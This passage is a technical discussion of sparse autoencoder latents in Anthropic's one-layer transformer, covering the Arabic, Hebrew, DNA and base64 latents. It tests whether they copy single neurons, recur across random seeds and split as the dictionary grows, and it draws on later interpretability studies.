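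A block of Arabic tokens at the top of a latent's list is weaker evidence than it looks, because tokens from one script probably have similar unembedding vectors and accidental interference can raise them all together. The stronger evidence for the 2023 latents is that each one promotes the kind of text it responds to. Interference could put some script at the top of a list, but it would be very unlikely to match Hebrew to the Hebrew latent, Arabic to the Arabic latent and nucleotides to the DNA latent. For Arabic, the ablations also show directly that the effect improves predictions.

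Large weights can also reflect a latent's real effect on the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues describe a Chinese latent whose largest positive weights are on the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Removing these weights made the model worse. The latent's strongest negative weights suppressed tokens in Latin script, as expected for a Chinese latent.

Their results only partly support the idea that the central peak is noise. They ranked the connections in their expanded model by how much each affected the predictions, and removing the bottom 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But in a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were at least slightly helpful on average. Many had effects too close to zero to be sure of the sign, but the researchers still estimated that tens of percent of all connections help. Some of the small weights in the 2023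 plots may therefore be useful, even if no single one matters much.

### Activations that never reach the output

The MLP output matrix maps 512 neuron activations to 128 numbers, so at least 384 independent directions in the activations have no effect on the model's predictions. The autoencoder's loss weights all 512 dimensions equally, so the autoencoder uses part of its capacity to reconstruct activity that doesn't affect the predictions.

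Neel Nanda raised this point about his own replication, in which 2,048 neurons feed a residual stream of 512 dimensions. As in Anthropic's model, three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron activation space are unused. He found that a significant fraction of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors lay in the unused part, and suggested training autoencoders on the MLP layer's output instead.

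Another reason to test the output separately is that an encoder vector can read from the unused directions, so a latent could detect Arabic with high specificity and sensitivity using information that never reaches the predictions. If the latent's decoder direction also lay entirely in the unused part, its logit weights would all be zero and ablating the latent wouldn't change the predictions. The second peak in the Arabic latent's logit weights rules out this extreme case, but it doesn't show how much of the decoder direction is in use. A random direction would have, on average, a quarter of its squared length in the part that affects the output.

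### Why the test is harder in deep models

In a deep model, a latent in an early layer affects the output mainly through later layers. Attention can carry its effect to other tokens, and later MLP layers can amplify, cancel or reverse it depending on the rest of the text. Logit weights capture only the direct path from the latent to the output, so a latent could have uninformative weights and still strongly affect the output. Ablation still measures the total effect on a given passage, but a change in the prediction no longer shows what the latent does by itself, because removing it also changes what the later layers compute.

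## Comparing the latent with single neurons

Some models have neurons that are already fairly monosemantic. If A/1/3450 copied such a neuron, it could still pass all the earlier tests, but anyone could have found the same feature by looking through the 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues accepted that some latents might match single neurons, and checked whether these four do.

### The search for an Arabic neuron

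The team first looked at the 20 examples that activate each neuron most strongly. Only one neuron had any Arabic in its top 20, which consisted of one Arabic example, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The 512 neurons have 10,240 top examples in total, and the same number of random tokens would include about 13 in Arabic. A monosemantic Arabic neuron would have Arabic at the top of its list, so it hardly matters here that the strongest examples can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic.

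*Towards Monosemanticity* next examines the latent's direction, which has one coefficient for each of the 512 neurons. If the latent were a copy of one neuron, one coefficient would be near 1 and the rest near zero. The Arabic latent has 27 coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1, so it draws on many neurons. A random direction of length one would have about 12, so the latent draws on the neurons less evenly than a random direction would.

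The Arabic latent's three largest coefficients by magnitude are all negative, so when the latent is active, it lowers the reconstructed activations of those three neurons. A copy of an Arabic neuron would instead raise that neuron's reconstructed activation.

The coefficients alone can't show whether a latent differs from every single neuron, because many neurons might partly cancel one another and leave a sharpened version of one neuron. The researchers therefore also looked for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with the latent's over about 40 million examples. They trusted this method more because, in rare cases in earlier experiments, it had found a similar neuron when the largest coefficients had not. They suggested that differences in scale between neurons may explain this.

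Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.2 on Arabic and zero elsewhere, while another averages 2 on most text and 3 on Arabic. An Arabic latent has to add 0.2 to the first and 1 to the second, so its coefficient for the second is five times as large, even though only the first is specific to Arabic. Pearson correlation doesn't depend on scale and would be higher for the first neuron.

The neuron most correlated with A/1/3450 is A/neurons/489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up only a small part of the text that activates it. Bricken and colleagues point out that sharing a neuron between languages makes sense under superposition, because a passage is rarely in two languages.

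The Arabic latent's logit weights also clearly separate Arabic tokens from the rest, unlike those of neuron 489. Many of the tokens that the neuron promotes most are Russian or Korean. Its weights on Arabic tokens are only very slightly positive overall, and some are negative.

### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

A/neurons/67 is the neuron most correlated with the DNA latent, but DNA makes up a tiny part of what activates that neuron. The neuron with the largest coefficient is A/neurons/227, which has no DNA among its top examples.

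The base64 latent comes closest to having a matching neuron. A/neurons/470 responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and its correlation with the latent is only 0.18. The neuron raises the logits of base64 tokens somewhat, but it raises those of other tokens, such as filename endings, much more. Anthropic had found a base64 neuron in an earlier model, so this model could plausibly have had one too.

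The neuron most correlated with the Hebrew latent is again 489, with a correlation of 0.1. No neuron had characters from the main Hebrew block in its top examples.

The neurons could still respond to the context despite these low correlations. As with the proxies, the squared correlation is roughly precision times recall, this time with the neuron treated as a detector of the latent's activity. For Hebrew, that product is 0.01, so neuron 489 could be active on every token that activates the Hebrew latent if those tokens were only about 1% of all the tokens that activate the neuron. The neuron may well help to represent Hebrew, but "Hebrew" would be a bad label for it.

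### How common are neuron copies?

In a comment published with the study by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda reported how widely latents spread over the 2,048 neurons of the model in his replication. About 4% of the latents were each explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The other 92% were "dense", meaning they drew on many neurons.

Nanda's threshold for "dense" was fairly generous. He squared each latent's decoder coefficients and called the latent dense if the ten largest squares made up less than 35% of the total. In a random direction, the ten largest would make up about 5%, so a latent at 30% would count as dense despite relying heavily on ten neurons. Nanda also found that the coefficients were much more uneven than in random directions, which is consistent with what the Arabic latent's 27 large coefficients suggest. He could not rule out that the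 autoencoder had added noise to directions that were really sparser.

Templeton and colleagues ran a similar check on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their autoencoder read the residual stream, which includes the outputs of all earlier MLP layers, so a latent could have reflected a neuron in any of those layers. They compared a random sample of latents from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, and the best-matching neurons they inspected had almost nothing in common with the latents.

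Copies of neurons can be much more common in other dictionaries. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 public transcoders and counted a latent as a match if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, matches made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size. They accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations because they fired much more often than other latents. Matches were much less common in early layers. Nanda's percentages count every latent equally, so a few frequently active matches would barely affect them.

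### Groups of neurons and linear probes

The 2023 checks show that no single neuron can replace any of the four latents, but they don't rule out that a small group of neurons could. For example, if one neuron were active on Arabic and Russian, and another on Arabic and computer code, neither would be specific to Arabic, but text that activated both would probably be Arabic.

A weighted sum of neurons can detect Arabic as well as the latent does, because the latent's encoder computes such a sum, then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. A linear probe trained on labelled Arabic text could learn the same weights, so the best possible probe detects Arabic at least as well as the latent. The autoencoder's advantage is that it needs no labels, so researchers don't have to suspect in advance that a model represents Hebrew. The same training run also produces thousands of other latents.

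This advantage largely disappears if someone already has labels. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who tried 113 classification tasks and found that sparse autoencoders did not outperform ordinary logistic regression.

### The case for neuron baselines

Neurons can also work well as the units of an explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, the small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They chose units using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 other pairs.

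To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured *m*, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every unit is fixed at its average. If the difference is 4 logits in the full model, 3.8 with the circuit and zero with nothing, faithfulness is 95%. They also measured completeness by fixing the circuit's own units and checking whether the preference disappeared.

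Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices:

- **The baseline.** Earlier work had used the MLP layer's outputs instead of its neuron activations. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
- **The method for choosing units.** Most studies ranked units by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs, which can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear parts as constants for a given input and needs only one backward pass.

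With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neuron circuits were as small as circuits of autoencoder latents. Results for two Gemma 2 models also supported using neurons.

They also traced how a version of Llama trained for chat answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 important neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named a different state's capital. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

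Arora and colleagues argue that every new dictionary method should be compared with neurons. Neurons are part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues compared the latents with only one neuron at a time, so their study doesn't meet this standard.

Standard benchmarks also show only a small advantage for autoencoders. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the SAEBench tests on neurons and on autoencoder latents. One test trains classifiers to read properties such as sentiment from the units' activations:

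| Model | Autoencoder latents | Neurons | Neurons of an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.837 |

The last column shows that a model with random weights scores nearly as well, so this test is a poor way to tell whether a unit means anything. The absorption score has the same problem. Neurons scored 0.000, better than the autoencoders' 0.087 and 0.097, but random models also scored below 0.01.

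### What latents can still add

A small circuit doesn't require monosemantic neurons. The agreement test uses short English sentences built from templates, so a neuron's other meanings may never come up. For example, one neuron in the circuit has large negative activations on plural subjects in English, but its positive activations seem to be on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". (Llama's neurons can have negative activations, unlike those of Anthropic's one-layer model.) The neuron can help predict "have" without having the single meaning across all text that Bricken and colleagues wanted from a unit.

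Shabalin and Piotrowski found direct evidence that neurons miss some specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they chose the neuron and the transcoder latent that best detected it. The neurons' average score was 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But in each unit's strongest example from ordinary web text, the latents were active on the intended phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, and the neurons for almost none. A neuron can therefore score high on a detection test while mainly responding to something else, which is another reason for caution about the benchmark results.

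Their results for neurons' broader behaviour were similar. In an automated interpretability test, neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on their strongest activations, but clearly worse on examples from the whole activation range. This suggests that some neurons can be fairly clean detectors if only activations above a high threshold are counted. That wouldn't work for Arabic in Anthropic's model, since almost none of the neurons' strongest examples are Arabic.

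In one case study, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, but none was specific to "red". The transcoder had latents that were specific to "red", each combining two to four neurons. These latents had a clearer meaning than any single neuron, but a small group of neurons could have provided the same information. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They are also unsure whether the model itself represents all the concepts that transcoders find, because most latents that don't match a neuron don't reappear when the transcoder is retrained.

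Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, while Anthropic's model has 512 in its only MLP layer, so a concept as broad as Arabic script is more likely to have its own neuron in Llama. Llama also uses a different kind of MLP layer, which Arora and colleagues suggest may allow more features without making the activations less sparse. Their success with neurons in Llama is therefore weak evidence that neurons would work as well in the one-layer model.

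Researchers could easily run a neuron baseline for the four latents. For Arabic, they could train probes on the best one, two, five, ten and more neurons, using the script proxy for labels, and compare their precision and recall with the latent's on new text. The 40 million tokens used for the correlations include about 52,000 Arabic ones, which is plenty. They could then compare the effects of ablating the chosen neurons and ablating the latent. If the group included neuron 489, ablating those neurons would probably also disturb predictions in Russian and Korean, even if the group detected Arabic perfectly.

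## Looking for the same latent in another model

The tests so far use one transformer and one dictionary, so any of the four latents could still be an accident of training. To check, Bricken and colleagues looked for the same latents in transformer B, which differs from A only in its random seed. They trained a dictionary called B/1 on transformer B, with the same settings as A/1 but on activations from different tokens.

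A latent's direction is a pattern over its own transformer's neurons, and neuron 100 in A does not correspond to neuron 100 in B. Comparing directions across the two would be meaningless, so the researchers compared activations. They ran both transformers on the same 40,960,000 tokens, calculated the Pearson correlation between a latent in A/1 and every latent in B/1, and chose the B/1 latent with the highest correlation.

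| Latent | Closest latent in B/1 | Correlation between the two | Correlation with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | B/1/1334 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DNA | B/1/3680 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Hebrew | B/1/1901 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| base64 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

Each latent correlates more strongly with its counterpart in the other model than with its proxy. If the Hebrew proxy accounted for everything the two Hebrew latents have in common, the correlation between them could be at most 0.55. It is 0.92, so they must share much that the proxy misses, such as firing on spaces or staying inactive on the first halves of letters. The same argument applies to base64, where the limit would be 0.38. Random errors in one dictionary are therefore a poor explanation for the low proxy correlations.

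The four latents also have better matches than most. The median latent in A/1 has a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in B/1. When the team matched the two transformers' neurons in the same way, the median was 0.46. Part of this gap may arise because each latent had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had 512.

Superposition could also explain the gap, because two networks could represent the same features but combine them differently in their neurons. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculated that if a neuron in one network responds to a single feature and its match in the other mixes *n* features equally, the two neurons' correlation is 1/√*n*, or 0.58 for three features.

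They then trained pairs of toy networks on 64 known features, changing only the random seed within each pair. The two networks in each pair combined their shared features differently. With 16 or 32 neurons, autoencoder latents matched much better across the pair than neurons did. With eight neurons, latents matched worse than neurons, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common. Latents also matched better than neurons in two kinds of image classifier, except in an intermediate layer of one of them.

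### Comparing effects on predictions

Two latents that fire on the same tokens could still affect the predictions differently, so their logit weights can be compared as well. For the Arabic pair, the correlation between these weights is only 0.23, although both latents strongly promote Arabic tokens, which cluster at the top right of a scatter plot. The correlation is low because it counts every token in the vocabulary equally, and most other tokens form a central cloud that Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference.

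This effect can be strong. Suppose 0.5% of the vocabulary is Arabic, both latents give every Arabic token a weight of 7.7, and all other weights are independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two latents' weights is then only 0.23, even though their weights for Arabic tokens are identical.

The most extreme case in the study is the pair A/1/3949 and B/1/3321. Both fire on `pone`, an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as `@pone.0082392`, and both predict the full stop that follows. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token with a large weight in both, and a single token can't outweigh the noise in the weights for the rest of the vocabulary. This noise may have little effect on the model's predictions, because other parts of the model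 already make most of those tokens very unlikely after `pone`.

A better comparison would use the latents' effects on real predictions. The team could have ablated every latent on every token, but this would have been expensive. They used a cheaper approximation, which they call attribution. If latent *i* has activation *f*ᵢ(*t*ⱼ) on token *t*ⱼ, its attribution score there is

$$f_i(t_j)\,v_{i,\,t_{j+1}}$$

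where *v* is the latent's logit weight for the token that actually comes next. For example, an activation of 4 on `pone` and a weight of 2 on the full stop would give a score of 8. The latent's weights on tokens that never follow `pone` would not affect its scores there at all.

The researchers calculated these scores on a random sample of tokens and correlated the scores of latents from the two models. Pairs with similar activations tended to have similar attributions. They concluded that activation correlation is a good proxy for both kinds of similarity in these one-layer models.

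The formula guarantees some of this agreement, because a latent's score is zero wherever it is inactive. Two latents that never fire together therefore can't have a high attribution correlation, whatever their logit weights. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved a related result for two dictionaries trained on the same model. If the output depends linearly on the activations, the similarity of two latents' effects equals the similarity of their activations multiplied by the cosine between their output directions.

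The same algebra works for two models with a shared vocabulary. For the Arabic pair it gives roughly 0.91 × 0.23, or 0.21. The result is low because this measure counts the logits of all tokens, including those that could never come next. Attribution avoids that problem by counting only the token that does come next. However, it also leaves out plausible wrong tokens, so two latents could have similar attributions while raising the logits of different wrong tokens.

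### Evidence from less similar models

Transformer B is about as similar to A as a separately trained model can be. Bricken and colleagues call a match between their latents "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for".

The evidence for base64 is wider. In 2022, Anthropic researchers found a base64 neuron in a one-layer model that used SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons more monosemantic. The neuron raised the logits of mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words. That model and transformer A had different activation functions and somewhat different training data. Transformer A has no base64 neuron, so a model can apparently represent base64 with or without one.

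A base64 latent appeared so consistently in Anthropic's dictionaries that the team used it as a debugging check. If a new dictionary didn't have one, something had probably gone wrong in training. This check is useful, but it can weaken later evidence, because if researchers discard the dictionaries that lack a base64 latent, every dictionary they keep will have one.

The team also found latents similar to those in other published work, including detectors for German, French and title case, and some that predict places in Australia or Canada. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the matches with B because they rely on descriptions instead of activations, and two latents can both fit the label "French" but fire on rather different tokens.

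### What recurrence proves

The close counterpart in B is evidence that the Arabic latent is not an accident of A's starting weights. But both transformers learned from the same text, and the same method produced both dictionaries, so the latent might recur because Arabic script is a very clear pattern in the Pile, or because sparse autoencoders tend to pick out such patterns. A control with shuffled transformer weights and the latent's sensible effect on predictions both help with this question.

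A latent can recur even when people can't tell what it means. In his comment on the study by Bricken and colleagues, Nanda also reported that more than half the latents in his replication fired very rarely, and that almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction. The same direction appeared with other random seeds, which suggested to him that it was a real property of the model, but he could not work out what it represented.

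The comparison between A/1 and B/1 also changes both the transformer and the autoencoder. A close match holds despite both changes, but a poor match could result from either. The researchers suggest that the two dictionaries may have split features differently, or that the two transformers may have learned different features. Training several autoencoders on A alone would help separate these explanations. If their latents had a median correlation of 0.75 with one another, differences between autoencoders could explain most of why the correlation between A/1 and B/1 is 0.72 rather than 1.

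### Changing only the autoencoder's seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this kind of test on other models. They gave each autoencoder the same activations in the same order and changed only its random starting weights. Because all the latents described the same neurons, the researchers could compare their directions. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

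Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M with different random seeds, shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Comparing more seeds increased the matches only a little. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

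A/1 is probably more stable than these dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries and after longer training. They also found more overlap with ReLU autoencoders that have an L1 penalty, the type Anthropic used, than with TopK autoencoders. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents, the same size as A/1, had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

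Latents without a match were often easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. Yet the latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

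### Which latents are stable

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to find out what distinguishes the latents that recur (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contained one with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. A ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and a similar number of active latents had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

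Removing the stable latents damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Many of the unstable ones responded to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. Automated descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

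Unstable latents from different seeds had different directions but tended to occupy the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space, so they weren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but the latents for those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the seed affects which set an autoencoder finds. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the term "weak universality" when two dictionaries have similar spaces but different latents.

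Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although the input was still ordinary text and the method was the same. This is evidence that the text and the autoencoder alone don't explain why so many latents recur in a trained model. Automated descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly, so the problem was visible in seed stability but not in those scores.

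The text used to train an autoencoder affects which latents it finds. Peng and colleagues argue that an autoencoder with room for only some of a model's features will learn the ones most common in its training text. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, pairs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. The embedding model was the same each time, so this result doesn't show whether two transformers with different training data would learn the same features.

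### When two latents count as the same

All these percentages depend on how researchers define a match. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, compare decoder directions, while Anthropic's comparison with B uses activations. Suvorikova and colleagues showed that the two measures can disagree completely, because two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or fire together perfectly but have perpendicular directions.

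A match can also be closer in one direction than in the other. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example of two latents from different seeds that both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". They measured how much of each latent's activity, weighted by its squared activation, the other could account for. The second latent accounted for 99% of the first's activity, but the first accounted for only 55% of the second's, which suggests that the second had a broader role.

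The choice of test text also affects the measured agreement. Agreement among five dictionaries trained on a tiny story-writing model was slightly lower on stories about families than on stories about animals. The Arabic correlation of 0.91 comes from a large general sample in which very few tokens are Arabic. The two latents activate on much the same tokens in that sample, but they might differ more on Persian or Urdu, which make up only part of the Arabic-script text.

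### Where scripts and formats are likely to fall

The four matches in B are the best evidence that script and format latents survive a change of transformer seed. Work on neurons gives some support. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. They subtracted the correlation expected after randomly rotating the neurons' activations, and counted a neuron as universal if the average excess was above 0.5. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, but these included many that fire on non-English text. If language detectors recur even among neurons, where few units recur, they are good candidates to recur among latents.

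The evidence on whether the latents would reappear with a different autoencoder seed is more mixed. The Arabic latent is active on less than 0.2% of tokens, which is closer to the average for Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents than for their stable ones. Scripts and formats are also surface properties of text. But the Arabic latent fires on many different tokens and clearly affects the model's predictions, and A/1 is small and uses the more stable type of autoencoder. On balance, the four main latents would probably reappear in most dictionaries of this size and type.

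Narrower latents are less certain to reappear in another model. A/1/1016, for example, fires on the single token `\xd7`, so it is more like the word-fragment latents that were often unstable in GPT-2. In a larger dictionary, the main latents might also split differently from one seed to the next.

Researchers could test this by training several more dictionaries on transformer A and looking for each latent's match by direction and by activation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a further check and applies it to an image model. The check is to ablate a latent, separately ablate its match from another seed, and compare the two changes in the model's output. For the Arabic latent, both ablations should lower the probability of the same Arabic tokens by similar amounts.

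## How the base64 latent divides as the dictionary grows

A/1/2357 is one of three base64 latents in A/1. A/0, the smallest dictionary trained on the same transformer, has only one, A/0/45, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. A/2, with 16,384 latents, has many more. This is called feature splitting, and it makes A/1/2357 harder to interpret because the latent may reflect the researchers' choice of dictionary size as much as anything in the transformer.

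Dictionaries A/0 to A/5 share a sparsity penalty, so size is the main difference between them. The number of base64 latents grows more slowly than the dictionary. A/1 is eight times as large as A/0 but has only three times as many base64 latents, so most of its extra latents cover other things.

### Tracing a latent across dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues matched latents across dictionary sizes using a measure they call masked cosine similarity. For each pair of latents, they took the tokens on which one was active and calculated the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations there. They repeated this on the tokens where the other was active and kept the higher value. If it exceeded about 0.4, they connected the two latents.

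Restricting the tokens matters because a narrow latent is inactive on most of a broad latent's tokens. For example, a broad latent might have an activation of 1 on 1,000 tokens, and a narrow one might have an activation of 1 on 100 of them. Their cosine similarity is 1 on those 100 tokens, but over all tokens it is 100/√(1,000 × 100), or 0.32, which is too low for a connection.

The measure can also connect unrelated latents. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a latent in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries that had no clear meaning and was active on about 20% of tokens. It looked like the parent of nearly everything because it was active wherever most of the narrower latents were. Another latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active wherever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Cosine similarity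 ignores overall scale, so steady weak activations can count as much as strong ones.

Cao and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the narrower latent fires, and added the condition that both latents' decoder directions align with the probe's. The political latent's supposed parent did badly on this test, while two real subtypes of the time latent did well.

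Bricken and colleagues also compared directions, though less formally. All the dictionaries for transformer A describe the same 512 neurons, so their decoder directions can be compared directly. The team plotted the directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2 on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together when flattening a high-dimensional space. The base64 latents formed a tight cluster, as did the Arabic ones. UMAP can distort the distances between clusters, so the map is better evidence of which latents are neighbours than of how far apart the groups are.

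Cosine similarity doesn't reveal every split, so the researchers found some by inspection, such as the one for the token " P". A/0 has a latent that fires on every " P", as at the start of "Pattern". This seems wasteful because the model could learn what follows " P" without its MLP layer. Larger dictionaries have separate latents for " P" in different contexts, and these affect the predictions differently.

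### Letters and digits

The three base64 latents in A/1 together seem to cover the tokens on which A/0/45 is active. A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters and A/1/2364 on single digits. These two promote largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much lower logit weights to digits.

Bricken and colleagues attribute the exception to the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits into one token, as with the `89` in `Bq89mp`. The character after a single-digit token is therefore not a digit, even in a random string.

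Ten of the 64 base64 characters are digits, so a model that ignored the merging rule would give digits about 16% of the probability for the next character. After a single-digit token, that probability is wasted. Moving it to the other 54 characters multiplies each one's probability by 64/54, which lowers the loss by 0.17 nats. This estimate is rough because real tokens often contain several characters, but a separate latent for digits is clearly useful.

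The evidence for this account is fairly good. Anyone can check the tokenizer's merging rule, which implies a particular difference between the two latents' logit weights, and the team found that difference. The researchers probably noticed the difference before they explained it, so this is a weaker test than a prediction would have been, but the rule leaves little room to adjust the explanation to fit.

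"Towards Monosemanticity" gives no figures for how often each latent fires on letters and digits, though these would be easy to calculate. A stronger test would be to train another transformer with a tokenizer that never merges digits. Its dictionary might still have a latent for digits in base64, but that latent should no longer give digits unusually low weights.

### Base64 that encodes text

The third latent, A/1/1544, had no obvious rule at first. The clue was that it responded particularly to the token `ICAgICAg`. The base64 standard numbers its characters from 0 to 63, starting with A to Z as 0 to 25 and a to z as 26 to 51. Each number takes six bits:

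| Character | Number | Six bits |
|---|---|---|
| I | 8 | 001000 |
| C | 2 | 000010 |
| A | 0 | 000000 |
| g | 32 | 100000 |

The joined bits are 001000000010000000100000, which split into three groups of eight, each 00100000. That is the number 32, the code for a space in ASCII, the basic character code for English text. `ICAg` therefore decodes to three spaces and `ICAgICAg` to six, perhaps the indentation in computer code.

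Bricken and colleagues concluded that A/1/1544 responds to base64 that encodes ASCII text, rather than images or other data. They decoded the strongest examples for all three latents, and only the examples for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decoded to ASCII.

A model could benefit from this distinction because encoded text uses the 64 characters unevenly. Every ASCII byte begins with a 0 bit. This fixes one bit in each of the first three characters of a four-character base64 group, leaving 32 possible values for each. The first character, for example, must be a capital letter or one of a to f. Only one random group in eight meets all three conditions. The words and spacing of ordinary text restrict the characters further.

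Decoding an excerpt is difficult because it may begin in the middle of a four-character group. The researchers therefore searched each example for the substring that decoded to the most printable characters. This kind of search will find some printable characters in random data too. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so a random group of four base64 characters decodes to three printable ones about 5% of the time. A string of 24 characters has 21 places where a group could start, so on average about one will decode to printable characters by chance. Stretches of eight characters that decode to six printable ones would appear in only about 4% of such strings. The comparison with the other two latents is valuable because the same search found no text in their examples.

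The evidence for the ASCII explanation covers only the strongest examples, and the paper reports no specificity or sensitivity for it. A simpler explanation may also fit, which is that A/1/1544 might respond to long, familiar base64 tokens rather than to encoded text in general. `ICAgICAg` is a single eight-character token, so that exact string must have been common in the text used to build the vocabulary, whereas encoded random data hardly ever repeats an eight-character string.

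The following measurement would supply the missing figures:

1. Collect base64 strings from text that the autoencoder did not train on, and decode each from its first character. Label a string as text if, say, at least 95% of its bytes are printable ASCII.
2. Calculate the share of A/1/1544's active tokens that lie in the text strings. This is its specificity, and activations outside base64 count as false alarms.
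3. Calculate the share of tokens in the text strings on which it is active. This is its sensitivity.
4. Encode the same passages again with one or two extra characters at the front. This changes the base64 without changing much of the text: "the" becomes `dGhl`, but with a space in front it becomes `IHRoZQ==`.

The latent should keep firing in the last step if it responds to encoded text, but should often stop if it responds only to a few familiar strings. Its logit weights would provide another check, because they should be higher for tokens common in encoded text than for those typical of encoded images. Bricken and colleagues report a comparison of this kind only for the digit latent.

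### Similar decoders, different encoders

The three latents have similar decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues suggest this is because the latents have similar effects. All three promote base64 tokens, so they should correspond to similar patterns of neuron activity.

Similar directions make the latents hard to tell apart. Suppose two latents have decoder directions 40 degrees apart, and the neuron activations point along one of them with strength 1. If the encoder used the same directions, then before any bias the correct latent would be at 1 and the other at cos 40°, or 0.77. A bias of −0.77 would reduce the wrong latent to zero, but it would also reduce the correct one to 0.23.

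The encoder can separate the latents better by tilting its vectors away from each other. If each tilts outwards by 15 degrees, the angle between them grows from 40 to 70 degrees. Before the bias is added, the correct latent then has a value of cos 15°, or 0.97, and the other has cos 55°, or 0.57. A bias of −0.57 reduces the wrong latent to zero and leaves the correct one at 0.39, which longer encoder vectors can restore to full strength. These angles are invented for illustration, but the encoder vectors of the three base64 latents are tilted apart in this way while still being similar.

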